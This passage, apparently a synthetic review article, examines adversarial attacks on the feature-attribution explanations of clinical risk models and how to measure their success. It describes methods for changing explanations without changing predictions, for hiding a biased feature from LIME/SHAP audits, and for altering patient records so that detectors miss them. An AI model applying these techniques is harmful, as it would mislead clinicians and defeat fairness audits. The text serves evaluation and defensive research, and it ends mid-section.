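# Measuring attacks on the explanations of clinical prediction models

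## Feature attributions in clinical models and how they can be attacked

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of an adverse event, such as death within 30 days or readmission to hospital, usually as a probability. If the model is well calibrated, about 15 of every 100 patients with a predicted 15 percent risk of dying will die (Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Clinicians use the probability to decide what, if anything, to do. Many systems also show which measurements raised or lowered the probability, and researchers have found that an attacker can alter this explanation without changing the probability itself.

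The inputs come from electronic health records. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, divide these records into structured data (demographics, diagnoses, procedures) and unstructured data such as physicians' notes and images. Time-series models use the structured data as it accumulates, including heart rate and blood pressure measured at short intervals, laboratory values from each blood draw, and drugs as nurses give them. The model receives a hospital stay as a grid with a row for each variable and a column for each time point. Many cells are empty because not every variable is measured at every time point. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports that most cells in such data hold no observation, and that three explanation methods designed for dense, regular series fail on this data without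 adaptation.

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input pushed a model's output up (positive) or down (negative). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the inputs. The full set of attributions for one prediction is its explanation. For time series, the explanation is a grid of the same shape as the input, because the hour can matter as much as the variable. *DynSHAP* (2026) argues that clinicians need to see how a feature's effect changes over time, particularly where early decisions affect the outcome.

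### Where the numbers come from

Most attributions come from a procedure that somebody runs on a finished model, after the fact. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the best known of these, SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The calculation starts from a base value, the prediction one would expect knowing none of the patient's measurements. It then reveals the measurements one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. How far it moves depends on what came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The attributions then satisfy

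f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

where f(x) is the prediction, φ₀ the base value and each other φ the attribution of one of the M inputs. Exact computation is hard for complex models, and in practice software approximates it.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, takes another route. The user picks a baseline input x′, perhaps a record with neutral values. The method travels in a straight line from there to the patient's record x and accumulates the sensitivity of the output F to each input along the way:

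IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These attributions also sum to F(x) − F(x′), but the two methods can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the case to explain. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a Shapley calculation gives half to each. They thought preferring either answer was somewhat subjective.

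A network with an attention mechanism assigns an attention weight to each part of the record as it makes its prediction. These weights determine how much each part contributes to the next stage of the calculation, and reading them takes almost no extra computation. But standard attention weights are never negative, so on their own they can show that hour 3 of the record counted heavily, though not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

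In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how well six of these methods describe a model. They used three models and three tasks (predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis) on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They removed the inputs that a method marked as important and measured how far the predicted probability fell, then did the same with the inputs it marked as irrelevant. Integrated gradients and SHAP each beat a random choice of inputs in all nine combinations of model and task, although SHAP would have needed an estimated 300 hours to explain all 137,778 cases in the mortality data. Attention weights combined with gradients did best overall on the six combinations where the model had attention. LIME, a relative of SHAP that fits a simple linear model around the prediction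 being explained, did worse than the random choice in three of the nine. A clean explanation, meaning one that nobody has tampered with, may therefore still describe the model poorly.

### Reading the signs

For a risk score, a positive attribution means that a measurement raised the predicted risk relative to the baseline, and a negative one means that the measurement lowered it. Jin and colleagues describe the usual display as a heatmap with one colour for inputs that raise the output and another for inputs that lower it. They also point out that some methods, such as the classic saliency map, hide the difference between positive and negative evidence by taking the absolute value of each gradient.

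The sign of an attribution is easy to misread because it depends on the comparison, not on whether the reading itself is high or low. A heart rate of 95 might get a positive attribution when compared with a healthy adult's record and a negative one when compared with the average for a ward of patients with faster pulses. A positive attribution also doesn't identify a cause. A drug that supports failing blood pressure may well raise the predicted risk of death because doctors give it to patients who are already in danger, and withholding it would not help them. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

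### What an attack can change

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and separates attacks that change the data from attacks that change the model. An attacker might alter a few values in one patient's record or, with more access, retrain or replace the model. One attack it covers replaces a biased model with one that makes the same biased predictions on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME generate, so that the explanations look fair.

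Whatever the attacker changes, the prediction may move or stay, and so may the explanation.

| | Explanation looks as before | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction unchanged | No visible effect | Prediction-preserving attack |
| Prediction changed | Explanation-preserving attack | Both move, by accident or by design |

A prediction-preserving attack changes a model's explanation but not its risk score, so clinicians can't detect it from the score. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) argue that such an attack can be as harmful as one that changes the score, at least in medicine. Finding out why a model has put a patient at high risk may be the main priority, because the reason guides treatment, and a wrong reason might lead to the wrong treatment.

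An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction while the explanation still looks as expected. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses this name for attacks that alter the predicted label, and proposes an explanation method that provably exposes some of the altered inputs. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a classifier correctly labels a heart tracing as normal. After a small change to the signal, the classifier labels it abnormal, and the explanation concentrates on a stretch of the tracing that the attacker chose in advance.

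Wang and colleagues prove, under technical conditions, that changing every point in the signal even slightly spreads attribution outside the chosen stretch, and that the spread grows with the number of points outside it. Their attack therefore edits only short connected segments and alters the frequencies within them. If the attack works as they report, a stable explanation is poor evidence that the prediction is sound.

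SHAP and integrated gradients attributions must sum to the prediction minus the base value. If this attacker changes the prediction while the base value stays the same, at least one attribution must also change. The attacker can therefore preserve the general pattern of attributions, but not every value. Attention weights do not have this constraint.

Another difficulty is that the original explanation may look inconsistent with the new prediction. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) altered models so that a hidden trigger in the input changed the prediction. In one version, which they call full disguise, the original explanation stayed in place. This worked well for images, but they saw no point in using it on malware detectors, since a verdict of "benign" would appear next to a list of malicious features. For malware they preferred what they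 call a red herring, which changes the verdict and supplies a new explanation to match. Red herring attacks belong in the lower right of the table, along with ordinary attacks on predictions in which the explanation shifts as a side effect.

Attacks on explanations can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack tries to make the explanation as different as possible from the clean one, while a targeted attack tries to produce a particular explanation, called the reference explanation. An attacker needs a targeted attack to make a certain drug look harmful, but not just to make clinicians stop trusting the display. Vadillo and colleagues, like much of the older work on fooling classifiers, instead use "targeted" for attacks that aim at a specific wrong prediction.

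### Origins in image models

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) published what Baniecki and Biecek identify as the first adversarial attack on explanations. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* opens with a medical example in which a model classifies two pathology images that look identical as malignant, but the explanation highlights a different section in each. The highlighting would then be an unreliable guide for a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy.

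Ghorbani and colleagues experimented on 512 correctly classified everyday pictures. They adjusted the pixels step by step in the direction that most changed the explanation, while keeping the predicted label the same and limiting the change to each pixel to a small fixed amount. The explanations changed greatly, though integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. Random noise also changed the explanations considerably, so a changed explanation does not prove that there was an attack. At one noise level, on average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000.

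Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and let the attacker dictate the whole picture. They searched for an altered image x_adv that minimises

‖h(x_adv) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the explanation, hᵗ the reference explanation, g the network's output and x the original image, and γ sets the weight of the penalty for changing the output. After a few thousand steps, a photograph of a dog had the explanation of a photograph of a cat. In another case, the explanation became a line of text stating that it had been manipulated. The typical change in the network's output was around a thousandth.

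The geometry in the paper's title is that of the surface formed by all inputs that produce the same output. Many explanations rely on the gradient, which is perpendicular to this surface. Where the surface curves sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction substantially while keeping the output constant. A purely linear model has a flat surface and the same gradient everywhere, so this kind of attack cannot work on it.

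One of the three attacks that Ghorbani and colleagues devised shifted importance towards a region chosen beforehand, in one case a cloud above a truck, so Dombrowski and colleagues were a little unfair to describe the earlier attacks as untargeted. Both groups simplified the attributions by ignoring their signs. This loses little for a photograph, since the viewer mostly wants to know where to look, but a clinician reading a risk score also wants to know whether each measurement raised or lowered it.

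Research on these attacks continues. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends targeted manipulation to models that link images with text, and *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) manipulates the explanations of detectors for faked audio. *eXIAA* (2025) describes a single-step attack on image explanations that needs no access to the model's weights, and suggests that the approach could extend to time series and tabular data. An attack for health records had already appeared in 2023.

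### The worked patient

In this invented example, a model predicts an intensive care patient's risk of death from three variables over four hours: lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen; systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure readings; and heart rate. The example assumes that no values are missing, although most patients' charts would lack some lactate values.

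The clean explanation:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Systolic pressure | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Heart rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The attacked explanation:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Systolic pressure | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.5 | 0.4 |
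| Heart rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Each grid sums to 1.3, which is too large to be a probability, so we assume the attributions are in log-odds, a scale on which many risk models add up evidence before converting the total into a probability. If the base value corresponds to a risk of 10 percent, adding 1.3 raises the risk to about 29 percent. Both grids have the same base value and the same total, so the prediction is unchanged, which makes this a prediction-preserving attack.

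Only four of the twelve cells differ. The attribution for lactate falls by 0.6 at hour 4 and rises by 0.6 at hour 3. At hour 4, the attribution for systolic pressure rises by 1.0 and the attribution for heart rate falls by 1.0. An attacker who must keep the prediction fixed has to offset any increase in one cell with an equal decrease elsewhere.

The risk on the screen is 29 percent with either explanation. A clinician who saw the clean explanation would conclude that the danger is current and mainly due to lactate, that heart rate is adding to the risk, and that blood pressure is the only reassuring sign. That might prompt a search for tissues short of oxygen in a patient whose blood pressure is holding up. A clinician who saw the attacked explanation would conclude that the lactate problem peaked an hour ago and is fading, that blood pressure is now the main concern, and that heart rate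 is reassuring. Treatment might well then focus on blood pressure.

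## Stating the attacker's goal and limits before scoring

Whether the attack on the patient in the worked example succeeded depends on what the attacker wanted. The absolute differences between the clean and attacked grids add up to 3.2, while the absolute values in the clean grid add up to 2.5. That would satisfy an attacker who only wanted the explanation to be wrong, but it may be a poor result for one who wanted clinicians to see a particular explanation.

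### Matching the measure to the goal

*Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records* (Razmi, Lou and colleagues, 2023) presented the first attack on the explanations of models that use sequential health records. Φ(X) is the explanation for a record X, and X̃ is the altered record. An untargeted attacker maximises the distance ‖Φ(X̃) − Φ(X)‖, and a targeted attacker minimises ‖Φ(X̃) − ω†‖, where ω† is the reference explanation. Razmi and colleagues ran the targeted version. They suggest taking the reference from a randomly chosen patient, or averaging the explanations for patients in the other class, so that the forged explanation looks like one a real patient might have.

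Suppose the attacker in the worked patient example wanted the explanation to attribute everything to systolic pressure at hour 4, with 1.3 in that cell and 0 in the rest. The clean explanation is 3.8 away from this reference, and the attacked one is 3.0 away. The attack moved the explanation by 3.2 but brought it only 0.8 closer to the reference. If a study's attack aims for a reference but the study reports only the distance from the clean explanation, a failed attack can look successful.

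An explanation-preserving attack succeeds when the distance between the explanation after the attack and the one the viewer expects is small. The expected explanation may be the clean one or, as in the attack on heart tracings, one that the attacker chose in advance. An attacker who does nothing gets a perfect score on distance from the clean explanation, so the score is meaningful only for cases in which the prediction changed.

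| Goal | Quantity to measure | Success | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the explanation anywhere | Distance from the clean explanation | Large | Must stay |
| Move it to a reference explanation | Distance from the reference, next to the clean explanation's distance from it | Small | Must stay |
| Keep it while the prediction changes | Distance from the expected explanation | Small | Must change |
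| Hide one feature | Rank or size of that feature's attribution | Low rank or near zero | Must stay |

If the measure is an overlap instead of a distance, the directions in the first three rows reverse.

### Hiding one feature

The usual attacker here is a model's owner who needs the model to pass an audit. A hospital auditing a readmission model might check whether it relies on race by looking for race in the explanations.

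Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, started with classifiers made as biased as possible. One, for the 6,172 criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset, predicted high risk for every African American defendant and low risk for everyone else. They built similar classifiers based on race for 1,994 US communities and on gender for 1,000 German loan applicants.

To hide the bias, Slack and colleagues trained a random forest to tell real records from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate, and then built a combined model:

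e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased classifier, and ψ is a harmless classifier that uses only one or two decoy features. Slack and colleagues ranked the features for each test record by attribution, then counted how often the sensitive feature and the decoys appeared in the top three. The table gives the share of test records in which the sensitive feature was no longer ranked first, and how often the classifier built to fool SHAP still made the same prediction as f.

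| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with f (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME agreed with f every time. SHAP was harder to fool, particularly with two decoys. Slack and colleagues' explanation is that SHAP's attributions have a fixed total, and when no single feature accounts for it, SHAP tends to spread it over several, including the sensitive one. They claim in their introduction that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important for any test record, which is too strong for the SHAP results.

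On the communities data, the attack removed race from first place in every case, but a quarter of the predictions no longer matched the biased classifier (last column). If the harmless classifier splits its predictions evenly and has no relation to race, it would agree with the biased one about half the time by chance. The 25 percent disagreement would then mean that about half of the real records went to the harmless classifier, and SHAP was right to leave race out for those records.

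A hidden feature may also still appear in the explanation. With LIME and one decoy, the sensitive feature ranked second or third about as often as features the classifier ignored. A feature can't be hidden better than that, so the benchmark should be the rate for ignored features, not zero.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026), which proposes a rival explanation method, repeated the attack in ten experiments. In nine of them, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5 percent of cases. The paper also splits the remaining cases into those where the decoy ranked first and those where some other feature did. Only the first kind shows the attack working as designed, because a weak explanation method can rank the wrong feature first even without an attack.

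For this goal a yes-or-no measure works well. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, describe an auditor who checks whether the sensitive feature appears among the attributions, and an attacker who needs it not to rank highly. The auditor has one question about one feature, and a display that lists the top K features either includes it or doesn't. The attack success rate is then

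(cases with the feature in the top K before the attack and outside it after) ÷ (cases with the feature in the top K before the attack)

The denominator leaves out patients for whom the feature never mattered, since there was nothing to hide.

K should be the number of features that the auditor actually sees. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give an example where the choice of K decides the result. They grouped people's ages into 12 bands without changing the income classifier or SHAP. For one person, the attribution for age fell from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth. This would hide age from an auditor who sees the top three features, but not from one who sees the top ten. They could also reduce the importance of race to nearly 0 by merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into a single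 category. An analyst could make any of these changes innocently, to tidy up a chart.

An attacker may not need to alter a sensitive feature to hide its contribution. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack on a model of heart attack risk that conceals the contribution of sex by altering three other columns, but not the sex column, in the dataset used to compute the explanation. An audit therefore needs to keep both that dataset and the model fixed.

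Clinical examples are still few, and the most recent one is hard to interpret. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) uses 520 patient records from a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset, with gender as the protected feature. The attacker can change only the list of scores the model outputs, not the model or the records. The attacker sorts the patients by score and goes down the list. Wherever a woman is directly above a man, the attacker swaps the two with a set probability, so that each takes the other's score. The attacker makes several passes through the list.

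The gap between the sexes in the share of favourable predictions went from 0.47 to −0.01 with logistic regression, a swap probability of 0.25 and ten passes. Based on charts, Khan and Khan describe the SHAP value for gender after the attack as "effectively zero". However, a fairness measure that compares error rates between the sexes got worse, going from 0.03 to −0.26, where 0 is ideal.

The list holds the same scores as before, but they now belong to different patients, so anyone treating one of these patients sees a different prediction. The near-zero attribution is partly accurate, since the altered scores do differ less between men and women, but it hides the fact that gender decided whose scores were swapped. Whether an attribution is "effectively zero" also depends on the scale. An attribution of 0.01 is negligible beside a total of 1.3 but substantial beside a total of 0.02, so a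 report should give the clean value and the typical size for features that the model ignores.

Time series add another problem, because positive and negative attributions can cancel when summed over time. To test whether an attack has hidden a variable, it is safer to add absolute values. In the worked patient, the attributions for heart rate sum to 0.8 before the attack and −0.2 after it, so heart rate drops from second of the three variables to last when they are ranked by the size of these sums. The −0.2 combines positive values in the first three hours with −0.6 in the fourth. With absolute values, heart rate goes from 0.8 to 1.0 and stays second, which fits the grid, where heart rate is still clearly visible.

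### What "prediction unchanged" means

Three of the four goals require the prediction to stay unchanged, but researchers mean different things by this. Ghorbani and colleagues required only that each picture keep its label, while Dombrowski and colleagues penalised any change in the network's output. The difference is large for a risk score. If the worked patient's model calls a risk above 50 percent "high", an attacker can raise the score from 29 to 49 percent without changing the class. That is a rise of 0.86 in log-odds, which the attacker can add to a cell without subtracting anything elsewhere. A clinician who sees the percentage would notice the change immediately, but one who sees only "low risk" would not.

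In the first version of their attack, Razmi and colleagues penalised the attacker only when another class overtook the original one. Altered records tended to keep their original label but lie near the boundary between classes, and the change in confidence could give the attack away. They tried two replacements for this penalty. One penalises any difference between the old and new output distributions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The other requires the original class to stay ahead by a margin, which they set at 0.8.

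Only the first of these is meant to keep the score the same. In a two-class model, a margin of 0.8 in log-odds lets the attacker move a surviving patient's predicted risk of death to any value up to about 31 percent. The risk for the patient in the worked example could go from 29 percent to 5 percent without penalty.

A study should therefore state a tolerance for the score, which it can sensibly base on the display. If the screen shows whole percentages, the attacked score should round to the same one. Where staff use the model to decide who comes first, the patient's place in the queue matters too. In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) attack models that rank patients by expected survival. They warn that a patient in critical condition could lose priority for intensive care to someone less urgent. On a crowded ward, a small change in score might be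 enough to change the order.

### Whether the altered record could exist

An attack that needs a systolic pressure of 900 is not a realistic threat, because no patient has such a reading. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) found that realistic constraints on features give significant resistance to attacks that ignore them, though attacks designed with those constraints in mind still succeeded. Success rates from unconstrained attacks are therefore likely to overstate the danger.

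*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven properties of a convincing altered record. Four can be computed: how far the record moved, how many features changed, how unusual the result is for the dataset, and how much the attack disturbed features that normally vary little. The other three require knowledge of the field. Some features, such as date of birth, should not change. The rest must stay within a feasible range, and related features must remain consistent with each other.

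Range limits are the easiest to impose, but they are also easy to get wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for patients under 60, 150 for those up to 80, and 160 after that. These look more like limits on healthy pressure than on possible pressure. Many real patients exceed them, so applying these caps to an intensive-care dataset would exclude genuine records and make the attacker look weaker than they are.

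Keeping variables consistent with each other is harder. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues point out that type 1 and type 2 diabetes are next to each other in the diagnosis coding system but almost never occur in the same patient, so swapping one code for its neighbour can produce a history that no doctor would believe. They allow a replacement only if the two codes occur together often enough in real records.

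Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, tested numerical records from 83,978 intensive-care patients, with death as the outcome. A domain expert judged that an attacker could change 45 of the 74 features. Five of the features depend on others, and four of these, including the highest and lowest invasive blood pressure readings, had no exact formula available. The researchers therefore trained regression models on genuine records to recalculate the dependent values whenever an attack altered a record.

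These attacks changed the model's predictions rather than its explanations. Two detectors then checked whether the resulting records looked genuine. An isolation forest flags records that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each record and flags those it rebuilds badly. Each detector learned from genuine records of the class the model predicted after the attack, and wrongly flagged 3 to 4 percent of them.

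| Attack on the intensive-care data | Success rate | Flagged by isolation forest | Flagged by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 99–100% | 95–97% | 50–78% |
| HopSkipJump | 98–99% | 20–30% | Rarely above 10–15% |
| Transfer attacks aimed at important features | 16–49% | Below 30% | Below 30% |

The boundary attack and HopSkipJump both query the target model many times, and their success rates are practically the same. But the isolation forest flagged nearly all the records from the boundary attack as anomalous, compared with less than a third of those from HopSkipJump. The success rates alone would give no reason to prefer HopSkipJump. The transfer attacks, which the attacker prepares on a substitute model, succeeded far less often than either.

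The same test may be easier to pass when the prediction does not change. Itzhakev and colleagues compare each altered record with its new class because a slightly altered record can still look normal for its old one. In a prediction-preserving attack, the record stays in its old class, so the test compares it with a class for which it can still look normal.

Their method also assumes that the dependent features don't depend on one another, and they leave circular dependence as an open problem. Circular dependence is very common in intensive care. In the worked example, the patient's heart rate and blood pressure affect each other, and each depends on its own value an hour earlier. A record can pass the detectors and still be impossible. For time series, it would be worth having a clinician review a sample of the altered charts as well, although Itzhakev and colleagues fairly object that expert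 review is subjective and doesn't scale.

### How much the attacker may change

The perturbation budget can limit the largest change to any one value (the L∞ norm), the sum of the absolute changes (L1), or the number of values changed (L0). Research on images mostly uses L∞ or L2 (the straight-line distance) because viewers don't notice tiny changes to every pixel. That reason doesn't apply to health records, where the choice between L∞ and L1 strongly affects which attacks are possible.

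Razmi and colleagues worked with 19 variables over 48 hours, or 912 cells per patient, each scaled from 0 to 1. An L∞ limit of 0.05, which caps the largest change to any cell, would let an attacker shift every cell by 0.05, for a total change of 45.6. But many of those cells contain a filled-in average instead of a measurement. To change one, an attacker would have to invent a blood test or tamper with the software that fills the gaps, yet the same limit applies to this as to a slight misreading of a real value. The L∞ norm also doesn't measure whether the changes alter a trend over several hours.

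They chose L1 because it counts every change, however small, toward the total, which gives the attacker little reason to alter cells that barely affect the explanation. In their experiments, the alterations were few and strong. But L1 also permits one very large change. If systolic pressure is scaled so that 50 to 250 mmHg becomes 0 to 1, a total limit of 0.5 allows a single reading to change by 100 mmHg. It seems best to limit both the total change and the largest single change, and to either forbid changes to cells without a measurement or count them separately.

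Itzhakev and colleagues prefer to count changed features because this reflects what an attacker would have to do in practice. They consider L2 and L∞ meaningful only if all features are numbers on a common scale. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues think counting is too crude for coded histories, where one code may carry far more information than another. They compare the whole history before and after the attack, using a similarity score from a neural network trained on medical codes. This is probably closer to what matters clinically, but the budget then depends on another model that might have its own weaknesses.

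Some attacks have no fixed limit on the size of the change. Razmi and colleagues add the total change to the attacker's objective as a penalty with an adjustable weight, so the attacker can make a larger change if the result improves enough to outweigh the penalty. A study of such an attack has to report the changes the attacker actually made. When the attacker alters the model, the age bands or the list of scores, the patient's record doesn't change, so every norm is zero. The limit for those attacks has to apply to each patient's prediction, as in the agreement rates that Slack and colleagues reported.

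## Why one success rate says too little

Once a study has fixed the goal, the tolerance for the score and the budget, it still has to summarise what happened to many patients. For attacks on predictions, the usual summary is the attack success rate:

(attacked cases in which the label changes as the attacker wanted) ÷ (all attacked cases)

If a model labels 200 patients "low risk" and an attack makes it label 150 of them "high risk", the attack's success rate is 75 percent, and anyone who checks the labels will get the same figure. The label comes from applying a cut-off, perhaps 50 percent, to a risk score, but the model's developers chose that cut-off and the hospital uses it.

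An explanation has no label to flip. Razmi and colleagues point out that it is a vector with many dimensions, which makes a clear yes-or-no measure of success hard to establish. The worked patient's explanation has twelve numbers, and a small change to the record could move most of them slightly. To get a success rate, somebody has to choose a distance d and a cut-off c:

S(c) = (cases where d(Φ(X), Φ(X̃)) > c and the prediction stays within tolerance) ÷ (all attacked cases)

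For a similarity, the inequality reverses.

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* that an attack on a classifier has a clear end point, the change of class. Most earlier attacks on explanations had no such end point, so they continued until they ran out of options or reached the limit on changes.

### Where published cut-offs come from

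Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. The review's online catalogue comes from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. According to its entry on adversarial attacks, researchers report either an aggregated distance or a success rate with a predefined threshold. Ghorbani and colleagues, and Dombrowski and colleagues, are among those who report distances.

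*SAFARI*, by Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), which the catalogue lists under thresholds, tests explanations of image classifiers. It counts two explanations as inconsistent if their correlation is below 0.4, consistent if it is above 0.6, and undecided in between. Huang and colleagues took this rule of thumb from a guide to correlation coefficients in an emergency medicine journal, and they say the thresholds may vary with the application. The undecided band is sensible because it stops a tiny difference in correlation from turning a failure into a success. But a convention for describing how strongly two variables are related is no evidence of when a person would read two explanations differently.

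In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) present ADV², an attack that changes an image's predicted class while keeping its explanation close to the original. There was no standard measure, so they marked the important pixels in each explanation and divided the number marked in both by the number marked in either. They called the new explanation "plausible" if the result was above 0.5, a cut-off borrowed from object detection. Deciding which pixels to mark requires a second cut-off.

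They then reported the average score for each explanation method. Every average was above 0.5, but individual explanations could still have failed. For example, four explanations scoring 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.55, even though half of them fail.

A cut-off of 0.5 also means different things on different measures. Top-K overlap is the share of the K largest attributions, by absolute size, that two explanations have in common. If two explanations share 13 of their top 20 cells, the overlap is 0.65, which is above the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues' measure would divide those 13 by the 27 cells that appear in either list, giving 0.48, which is below it.

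Burger and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They attacked LIME's explanations of a model that predicts a diagnosis from a patient's written description of symptoms. The attack swapped words for close substitutes without changing the predicted diagnosis. It succeeded if the similarity between the ranked lists of important words before and after the swaps fell below a cut-off. The table gives the success rate for three of their nine measures.

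| Similarity measure | Below 0.3 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.5 | Below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index (words in both lists ÷ words in either) | 6% | 52% | 98% | 100% |
| Kendall's tau (here, share of positions with the same word) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 (gives the top of the list more weight) | 0% | 0% | 8% | 28% |

Raising the cut-off for the Jaccard index from 0.4 to 0.5 nearly doubles the success rate. At 0.5, LIME looks almost defenceless on the first measure and fairly robust on the third. Burger and colleagues attribute the 100 percent success rates for Kendall's tau to LIME's own randomness, which can reorder a list even when an attacker contributes little.

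They ran the attack separately for each measure and cut-off, with 50 examples each time, so differences of a few points mean little and the attacks behind the cells are not identical. One of their examples avoids this problem by scoring a single pair of explanations on several measures. A patient describes heartburn, choking and stomach pain, and the attack changes "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". The two explanations have a similarity of 0.72 on the Jaccard index and 0.10 on Kendall's tau. With any cut-off between those values, the attack succeeds on one measure and fails on the other.

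### Four patients and two attacks

The cut-off can reverse the ranking of two attacks, as in this invented example. Attacks A and B each alter the explanations of the same four patients without changing the predictions. The table gives the top-20 overlap between each altered explanation and the clean one, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Success if below 0.5 | Success if below 0.4 |
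|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 100% | 0% |
| Attack B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% | 50% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, attack A looks twice as good as attack B. If the cut-off is lowered to 0.4 and the attacks stay the same, A never succeeds, while B still succeeds half the time.

Plotting the success rate against every cut-off shows where the ranking reverses. A's curve stays at 0 up to a cut-off of 0.45 and then jumps to 100 percent. B's curve rises to 50 percent as soon as the cut-off is above 0, stays there up to 0.6, and then jumps to 100 percent. So B is ahead for cut-offs up to 0.45, A is ahead between 0.45 and 0.6, and they tie above 0.6.

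The area under such a curve, for cut-offs from 0 to 1, equals one minus the mean overlap. It is 0.55 for A and 0.70 for B, so B is the stronger attack on average. The average needs no cut-off, but it hides how much the overlap varies between patients. An attack that left an overlap of 0.3 for all four patients would have the same average as B, although B replaces all of the top 20 for two patients and leaves most of it in place for the other two. That difference would matter a lot if patients 1 and 2 were the sickest on the ward.

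With more patients, a study can show the spread in a box plot, as Huang and colleagues do for 100 images, or give medians and quartiles, as Razmi and colleagues do for 100 records. Both can mislead when the results fall into two groups. For example, B's median overlap is 0.3, but no patient has an overlap near that. A curve over cut-offs or a dot for each patient keeps the two groups visible.

Small values of K make the curve coarse. With K = 5, the overlap can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so cut-offs of 0.45 and 0.55 give identical results. But changing the definition of success from "below 0.6" to "0.6 or below" raises attack B's success rate from 50 to 100 percent.

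Each overlap in the table is also only the best result the attacker found for that patient, and it doesn't show how hard that result was to find. To measure both, Huang and colleagues search for the change that most reduces the correlation with the original explanation, and separately estimate how often a random change within the budget would bring the correlation below 0.4. The lowest correlation found averaged 0.06 for a model that reads handwritten digits and 0.08 for one that classifies photographs of faces, so by that measure the two are about equally vulnerable. But about 2 percent of random changes brought the correlation below 0.4 for a typical digit, compared with fewer than one in a billion for a typical face. The budget for digits was six times as large, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

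### Success on the prediction and on the explanation

Wang and colleagues, whose attack on heart tracings appeared earlier, score explanation-preserving attacks separately on the prediction and on the explanation.

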